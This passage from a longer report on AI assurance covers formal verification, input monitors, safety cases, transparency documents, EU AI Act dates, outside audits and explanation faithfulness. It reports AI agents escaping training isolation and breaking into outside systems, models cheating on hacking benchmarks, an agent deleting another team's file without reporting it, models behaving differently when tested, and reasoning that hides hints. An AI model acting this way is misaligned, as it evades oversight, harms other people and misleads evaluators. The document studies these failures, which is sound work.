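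The main limit is the rule being proved. Most of the image problems test whether a network's answer stays the same under small changes, so a proof doesn't show that the answer was right. Small changes are also harder to define for language than for brightness. One set of problems concerns two small networks that classify users' messages, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each message into 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a message and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The tools then had to prove that every point in the box gets the same classification. Such a proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

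### Watching for unfamiliar inputs

Proofs about small changes to known scans do not cover a scan from a machine that the developers never tried. A monitor that runs alongside the program may detect such scans. It needs a sample of the training data and a way to measure how far a new scan is from that sample. For instance, if the training scans have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 10, a scan with a brightness of 150 is three standard deviations away. Practical monitors combine many measurements, often taken from the network's internal activity instead of the raw pixels.

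The developers then have to choose how unusual a scan must be to raise an alarm. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans come from an unfamiliar machine. The results for three thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scans caught | Unfamiliar scans missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Middle | 16 | 4 | 20 | 44% |
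| High | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

With the low threshold, five out of six alarms are false, and a busy doctor may start to dismiss them all. She can take alarms seriously with the high threshold, but half the unfamiliar scans reach the program without raising one. The choice is harder when unfamiliar scans are rare. If only 2 in 1,000 scans were unfamiliar, the middle threshold would still produce about 20 false alarms for every one or two correct ones.

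Developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate in advance by running it on familiar scans that they kept out of training. They cannot measure its miss rate in the same way, because it depends on machines and patients that nobody has sampled yet. The statistical guarantee is therefore much weaker for misses than for false alarms, where it is reasonable. The monitor can also miss scans that cause problems for the program but look normal. For example, a new machine might produce images of ordinary brightness and contrast in which small tumours are blurred, and the monitor would let them through. Flagging an unusually bright scan that the program may be able to read correctly is a less harmful mistake.

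An alarm is useful only if a safe response is possible. In the hospital, a doctor can read the scan without the program. Other systems leave no time for a person to take over. Rueß, for example, describes a future robotic copilot that would have to handle some emergencies without any structured handover to the human pilot.

A shield is an automatic fallback that checks each action a system proposes and replaces any that would break a rule. To build one, engineers model the system and its surroundings, work backwards from the outcomes they want to avoid, and block every action that could make one of them inevitable. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to cases where information arrives late, and tested them in driving simulators. A car at 10 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. If its sensor data is half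 a second old, the car may already be 5 metres closer to a pedestrian than the data shows, so the shield must brake at a measured distance of 15 metres. Cano Córdoba also built fairness shields, which override decisions only as much as needed to keep differences between groups within a set limit. A shield's guarantee holds only if the model matches reality. If the road is icy and the car slows less than the engineers assumed, 15 metres is not enough.

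Developers of AI agents monitor actions as well as inputs. The 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

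### Searching for bad behaviour before release

In adversarial testing, a tester chooses a rule and, as an attacker would, tries to find an input that makes the system break it. Finding one proves that the system can break the rule, because anyone can run the system on that input and see the result.

When the tester can see a network's parameters, the standard method is to follow slopes. The tester calculates how a small change in each input would move the output, nudges all the inputs in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the rule, and repeats. If an input leaves the permitted range, the tester moves it back to the edge. In the tiny network, suppose that the rule forbids a total above 2.5 for any *x* from 0 to 4. A search that starts at *x* = 2 has no slope to follow, because the total is 2 everywhere between 1 and 3, so it stops and misses the violation at *x* = 0,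 where the total is 3. Random restarts solve the problem here, since half of all starting points lie on a slope that leads to a violation. Ten random starts would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

Finding the trigger in a poisoned language model is much harder. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a guess with two correct words may look no more suspicious than a guess with none.

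The verification competition provides some evidence of how many violations searches miss, because stronger tools can check the same problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches by following slopes, found 1,007 violations, while the winner found 1,182. SuperSimple therefore missed at least 175, though it may have been unable to run some of the networks involved. The competition also includes networks in which the designers hid violations that this kind of search is unlikely to find, in order to expose verifiers that wrongly report a rule as proved. A company would make the same mistake if it took an unsuccessful search as proof of safety.

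Testers probe language models with text, and increasingly use other models to help. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment where it trains new ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) also announced independent evaluations by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) reports that recent models increasingly recognise tests. A model may therefore behave better in tests than in use.

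Auditors can also look inside a model, which might reveal a harmful tendency that no test has triggered. For example, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o that they could detect and weaken directly. However, they knew roughly what to look for because they had already seen the model misbehave. Failing to find a known pattern is little evidence against patterns that nobody has identified, so auditing a model's internals has much the same weakness as searching through its inputs.

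### Building a safety case

None of these methods settles whether a hospital should use the program. An assurance case, or safety case, brings together different kinds of evidence to inform that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides them into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions in which the case applies).

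Suppose the hospital's objective is that a doctor working with the scan program should miss at most 3% of tumours. It limits the scope to adults and to the new machine. A small safety case could rest on four claims, each with its evidence and its doubts:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The program misses at most 1% of tumours within the scope. | It marked all 300 tumours in a test that used biopsy results. | Doctors order biopsies only when they suspect something, so the test contains few tumours of the kind they overlook. |
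| Doctors wrongly dismiss at most 2% of correct marks. | They dismissed none of 150 correct marks in a trial. | They knew that researchers were watching, and they had no backlog. |
| Scans outside the scope do not reach the program. | A filter stopped all 500 such scans in a trial. | Up to 0.6% could still get through, and staff may enter a wrong age. |
| The program and the machine stay as they were in the test. | A daily check compares the program's files with the tested version. | The machine's maker may change how it processes images. |

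The argument connects the claims to the objective. Even if doctors never found a tumour that the program had left unmarked, the pair would miss at most 3% of tumours, 1% because the program failed to mark them and 2% because doctors wrongly dismissed its marks. The other two claims are needed because the test results would be of little use if the filter let portable scans through or the machine changed.

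The hospital can use these doubts to decide what to work on. It could follow patients for two years to find tumours that nobody biopsied, or install a monitor to detect changes in the machine's images. The doubts also add up quickly. If the hospital thinks each of the four claims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

Proofs can serve as evidence in such a case. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied the verification competition with three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The tools had to prove, for example, that errors of 5% to 40% in a few sensor readings would not change the estimate too much. Collins Aerospace notes that authorities will approve safety-critical aircraft functions only if they are designed and verified with highly reliable methods. In 2023, the company published a report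 with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on how formal methods could help assure learned components.

AI companies have also begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. This kind of training has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that under these guidelines several senior managers should review each case and any one of them should be able to veto the training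 run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

The argument that an advanced model is safe may have to change as its abilities grow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that a developer of current systems could argue that tests have found no ability to cause a catastrophe. This is the simplest argument, but the tests could have missed such an ability. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue instead that safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. OpenAI already accepts that it cannot rely on a model's good behaviour alone during research, so its argument there depends mostly on isolation and monitoring.

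If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. But safeguards often share a weakness, so the real risk can be higher. In July 2026, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal service for distributing software packages had let agents exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and had also given them a route to the internet. Treating these two barriers as independent in a safety case would have greatly underestimated the risk.

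A safety case can also omit a doubt that turns out to matter, and nothing in the method reveals the omission. The people who write it usually want approval and know the system well enough to make a weak step sound convincing. The managers who can veto training runs work for the same company, and their veto helps only if they have the time and inclination to look for gaps.

### What a guarantee can mean

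People use the word "guarantee" for a proof, a statistical bound and a reasoned argument, and these deserve different kinds of trust. If the verifier is sound, a proof holds without exception within its range, but that range may cover only tiny changes to a single scan. A test in which the program marks all 300 tumours measures something that matters more to patients, but the result can still mislead, by chance or because future scans differ from those tested. A safety case can address the hospital's actual decision, but somebody has to judge whether its argument is good enough.

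Guarantees become less like proofs as they get closer to what people want to know. A phrase such as "formally verified" can therefore mislead readers of a sales brochure. A doctor who reads it may trust a tumour-detection program more because she expects it to miss fewer tumours, but the engineers may have proved only that its marks don't move when the image gets slightly brighter.

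## Transparency: what is disclosed and who checks it

A sales brochure is a poor basis for trusting a scan-reading program, but developers also write more informative documents. Four kinds are common:

| Document | Main contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a data set came from, what it contains, who labelled it and how, and what it is unsuitable for | Developers and auditors |
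| Model card | A model's intended use, its known limits, and its test results for different groups and conditions | Buyers, and developers who build on the model |
| System card | Tests of a model and its safeguards, including attempts to misuse it, and the developer's reasons for releasing it | Regulators, researchers and large customers |
| Instructions for use | What a system is for, how accurate it is, when it may fail and how to supervise it | Organisations that use the system, and their staff |

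Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which give separate test results for different groups of people and conditions.

Separate results are useful because readers can recombine them. A ward manager who knows the scan program's accuracy on each machine can estimate its accuracy on her own mix of scans, which she can't do from the overall score alone. She may then decide that staff should read scans from portable machines without the program.

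Developers don't write these documents for patients. A patient may want to know whether a program helped to read her scan, how often it misses tumours in people like her, and whom to ask for a second opinion. She depends on the hospital to pass on what the developer told it.

Users rarely read long documents, and system cards for leading models often run to more than 100 pages. The documents can still help if one person at a hospital, for example, reads them and tells everyone else not to use an AI program on portable scans. But if nobody there has the time or skill to turn a document into a rule, disclosure will not change how staff use the program. Researchers, journalists and competitors also read system cards, which gives developers a reason to avoid claims that these readers could disprove.

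### What a user can learn from a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company has since replaced, includes results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that the card gave pass rates close to 100% and called the test "saturated", meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The card did not include an audit for cheating.

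A user could conclude that the model had produced the right flag in almost every exercise, but not that it had found the flags by hacking. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, gave 23 hacking tasks to 22 models under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flags from files belonging to the test itself.

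Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Because these rates differ so much, nobody can use Kouremetis's average to correct the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The problem isn't confined to one benchmark, though. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do.

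How much an inflated score matters depends on who is using it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into networks will overestimate the danger, which is the safer mistake. But a company that wants to use the model to test its own defences will overestimate how much protection it will get.

An audit for cheating would leave another gap, because models can recognise tests, as OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, and may behave differently in them. A card's results are evidence of how a model behaves when its developer tests it, but a user needs to try the model on her own work to find out how it behaves there.

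### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires some of this disclosure. It bans a few practices and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and often form the basis of other companies' products.

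Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, providers (the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name) must design it so that deployers (the organisations that use it) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metric used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm. They must also describe the human oversight arrangements that Article 14 requires and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

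This information goes to the hospital, not the patient. Another article requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but it applies only to the sensitive uses the Act lists. It therefore protects a job applicant ranked by a program, but generally not a patient whose scan is read by a medical device.

Article 50 is mainly for people who encounter AI in everyday life. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to infer their emotions or sort them by biometric features. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers can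 learn from the label that AI wrote the text, but they still have to judge whether it is accurate.

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Regulators therefore get the fullest account, and the public gets only the summary. Providers of some free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

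European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

| Date | Duties that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of artificial content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
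| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The law firm Cobalt warns companies not to overlook Article 50, which the postponement left largely in place. The European Commission has published guidelines on the article, and a voluntary code of practice covers the marking of AI-generated content.

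Missing technical standards caused much of the delay. Article 13 requires a provider to state a system's accuracy, but the Act does not explain how to measure it for a program that looks for tumours. European standards bodies are supposed to fill such gaps, and the law presumes that a provider who follows an official standard complies with the duties it covers. The standards are late, and so are many of the national authorities that should enforce the rules. The new dates apply even if the standards are still missing, although the regulation calls on the Commission to have them ready in time.

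The doctor may have to wait longer than the table suggests. Her program is probably a medical device, so Article 13 would not apply to it before August 2028. If the same version is on sale before then, the high-risk rules will apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Medical-device law already requires instructions for use, so she will have some information in the meantime, but perhaps not everything the AI Act would require.

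The amendment also weakened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The old rule was hard for small companies to follow, but the change makes it more likely that staff who read these documents will be unable to use even good instructions.

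### Why somebody has to check

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in December 2025, scores developers of large models on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how their models were used and what effects they had after release. The average may have fallen partly because the index had new questions and covered several companies for the first time.

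A developer earns points in this index by publishing information, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models work well or that everything it has published about them is correct.

Suppose 100 companies each sell one program that finds tumours in scans, and each claims that its program misses at most 1% of tumours. The claim is true of 60 programs. A hospital learns nothing about a particular program from reading the claim, because every company makes the same one, so the chance that it is true is still 60%. Now suppose auditors test every program, and all 60 good ones pass along with 10 of the others. A program that passed has a 60 in 70 chance, or about 86%, of being as good as its maker claims.

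The audit helps because a good program is more likely to pass it than a bad one. An unchecked claim may have no such connection to the program's quality. Trust based on such a claim is what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted, even if the program is good, because a worse program would have come with the same document. The 40 companies need not be lying. Some may have been misled by their own tests, as a developer would be if it counted cheated passes as successes.

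Under EU law, providers assess their own compliance before selling systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Biometric systems and many medical devices can need an outside assessor. The 2026 amendment strengthened supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information about these systems, inspect the company and fine it for misleading answers. These powers give companies a reason to be accurate even if the AI Office inspects only a few of them.

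### An outside review with most of the evidence removed

Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, repeatedly examined what Anthropic had published about this risk. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risk did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR considered weak because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

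*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next report, from August. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been true, but people who read only that version had no way to discover how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was.

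METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measurement was 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

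METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

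A UK parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same heading and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that reasons for withholding material from the public do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

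Anthropic has a good case against publication. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing a method for speeding it up could increase the danger as well as help competitors. Byrne's point still seems right, because a small group that can keep secrets could check the evidence without giving it to other developers. Under the AI Act, technical documentation similarly goes to regulators instead of the public.

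Confidential checking requires the public to trust the checker. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. Anthropic also decided which evidence readers could see, which is a more serious limit on METR's independence. METR disclosed this, so readers can at least lower their confidence in the result.

More outside audits may follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, so they may hire auditors before there are standards to audit against. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor is therefore not yet a reason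 to trust a company's models more, because that depends on what the auditors can see, what they find and how much of it they can publish.

### Testing from outside

Outsiders can also test a released model without seeing a developer's internal records. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which publishes results from 17 sets of safety tests. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

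Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Someone who placed an average level of trust in every AI agent on similar tasks would trust the first far too little and the second far too much.

The maker's name is also an unreliable guide to how often a model cheats. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A single model's rate can also vary by task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments with faulty programming tests, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives its rate in Gray Swan's scenarios as 4.1%. A user needs evidence about the particular model, ideally from work similar to her own.

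Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. This also addresses the objection that detailed disclosure helps people misuse AI. The tracker reports how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed, 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers can compare models without learning how to repeat those attempts. But outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, so they have to trust Gray Swan much as readers of the Anthropic review have to trust METR.

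The averages also need careful reading, because an agent with a rate of 4% might cheat occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or every time in one and never in the other 24. A hospital that wants an agent to clear old scans from a shared archive should care most about the storage scenario, where an agent with a low average could still cheat often.

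## Explainability: how explanations are made and whether they are faithful

An average error rate describes a program's performance over many cases, but a doctor has to decide whether to accept or dismiss one mark on one scan. The program might explain the mark by highlighting a ragged edge. The doctor can see that the edge is ragged, but she can't see whether it had any effect on the program's marking.

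An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. To test this, researchers may remove an input, plant a hint in a question or alter a network's internal state, then check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for a model's output. The best-known version uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a general method called SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2019) described Shapley values as the emerging "de facto approach" to attribution.

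Suppose a model estimates the risk of cancer from two facts: whether a spot has grown since the last scan and whether the patient smokes. It gives 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with growth alone, 0.3 with smoking alone and 0.9 with both. For a smoker whose spot has grown, the method has to explain the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

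| Order | Growth adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, then smoking | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Smoking, then growth | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two shares add up to 0.7. For a model with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(S) is the output when the model is given only those features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before *i*. This fraction is one half when there are two features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

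Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature shares, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up exactly to the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The shares are still easy to misread. The model gives a non-smoker with the same growth 0.5, but a reader who subtracts smoking's share of 0.25 from 0.9 might expect 0.65. The two figures differ because growth alone adds 0.3 and smoking alone adds 0.1, while the remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it equally between them.

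It is also unclear how to leave a feature out, since most models need a value for every input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several ways to fill in the missing value, which can give different shares for the same model. Suppose a model returns 1 if the spot has grown and 0 if it hasn't, and ignores smoking. In the data, half the patients smoke and have a growing spot, and the other half do neither. One approach fills in the missing feature with values typical of patients who share the known one. Knowing that a patient smokes is then enough to predict an output of 1, so growth and smoking get 0.25 each, although the model never uses smoking. *The Explanation Game* reports a similar case, in which SHAP gave substantial credit to an irrelevant feature.

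Another approach fills the gap with values drawn at random from all patients. Growth then gets 0.5 and smoking gets 0, which is right. But this creates patients unlike any in the data, such as non-smokers with growing spots, and a more complicated model might give odd predictions for them.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to those outputs, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. The result describes the model's behaviour only for inputs similar to the original.

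Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere, and this couldn't be seen from the test score. LIME can still miss the reason for a prediction. If a program calls every sepia photograph "retro", hiding patches of a photograph won't reveal why, because the remaining patches are also sepia.

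Researchers test whether an attribution is faithful by removing the features it credits most and checking whether the output changes more than when they remove other features at random. If the scan program's mark stays after a tester blurs the ragged edge, the edge probably wasn't the reason for it. If the mark disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the program may be reacting to a blurred patch unlike anything in its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this problem by training a language model on text with words masked out, so that missing words are familiar to it.

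In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested highlighting methods by replacing the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Some popular methods still produced much the same pictures. Those pictures mostly showed the edges of objects, which look like sensible reasons to a person whether or not the network uses them.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

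Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how much each factor contributed to the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for such people in 2017. Software searches for the case closest to the applicant's that would get a different decision, and reports how the two cases differ. The lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

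Suppose a lender's model subtracts twice an applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands of euros, and approves scores of 20 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €12,000 scores 40 − 24 = 16. She could reach 20 by earning €4,000 more or owing €2,000 less. Reducing the debt is the smaller change in euros. But if incomes typically vary by €20,000 between applicants and debts by only €5,000, the extra income is one fifth of the usual variation and the debt reduction is two fifths. An explanation method that measures changes relative to this variation will recommend earning more. Both answers are true, and which one she receives depends on a setting she never sees.

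Counterfactuals are unusually easy to test for faithfulness, because anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed case. It is harder to show that no smaller change would have changed the outcome, which takes an exhaustive search or a proof. The test also doesn't show that the change is possible, since a counterfactual might require an applicant to be five years younger.

For images, the smallest change that alters a program's output can be a faithful explanation but almost useless. A pattern of noise too faint for a doctor to see may be enough to make the program stop marking a suspected tumour on a scan. Developers can learn from this that their program is fragile, but the doctor learns nothing about why it marked the scan.

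### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace it.

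Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as a person's age. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate.

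A readable model needs no test of faithfulness because, as Lundberg and Lee point out, it is its own best explanation. But a model is only readable if it is small. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a model in which hundreds or thousands of features matter, even if they can see every weight.

The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models can't do every task. Nobody has a short list of rules for finding tumours or answering questions in ordinary language. One compromise is a network that scores concepts a doctor would recognise, such as "ragged edge" or "rapid growth", then combines the scores in a simple sum. The doctor can read the sum and correct any score that is wrong.

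Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied this idea to language. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding the concepts did not grow as the models got larger.

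This weakens the reply to Rudin but doesn't refute it, because Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading models and only its last step is readable. A user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, but an ordinary, opaque network determines how strongly each concept is present. Some of the output also passes through an unlabeled channel, because no list of concepts covers everything in a text. Testers can at least check the readable step directly by turning a concept up or down and seeing whether the text changes to match.

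### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It often improves the answer and looks like an explanation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how faithful it is. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a different option. The hint could be the user's guess, a mark beside one option or a line of leaked grading code. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should have mentioned it.

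*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader could not take detail as a sign of faithfulness.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and a model's size had little to do with it. The type of hint mattered more:

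| What the hint said | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Users who read only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

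Young found DeepSeek-R1 faithful 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference, and the scoring method may explain more. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication on 30 models from Redwood Research, also found DeepSeek-R1 more faithful than the original study had. When the researchers used the older Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the same texts, the rate fell close to the original figure. Nobody has established which judge is right, so comparisons within one study deserve more confidence than any single percentage.

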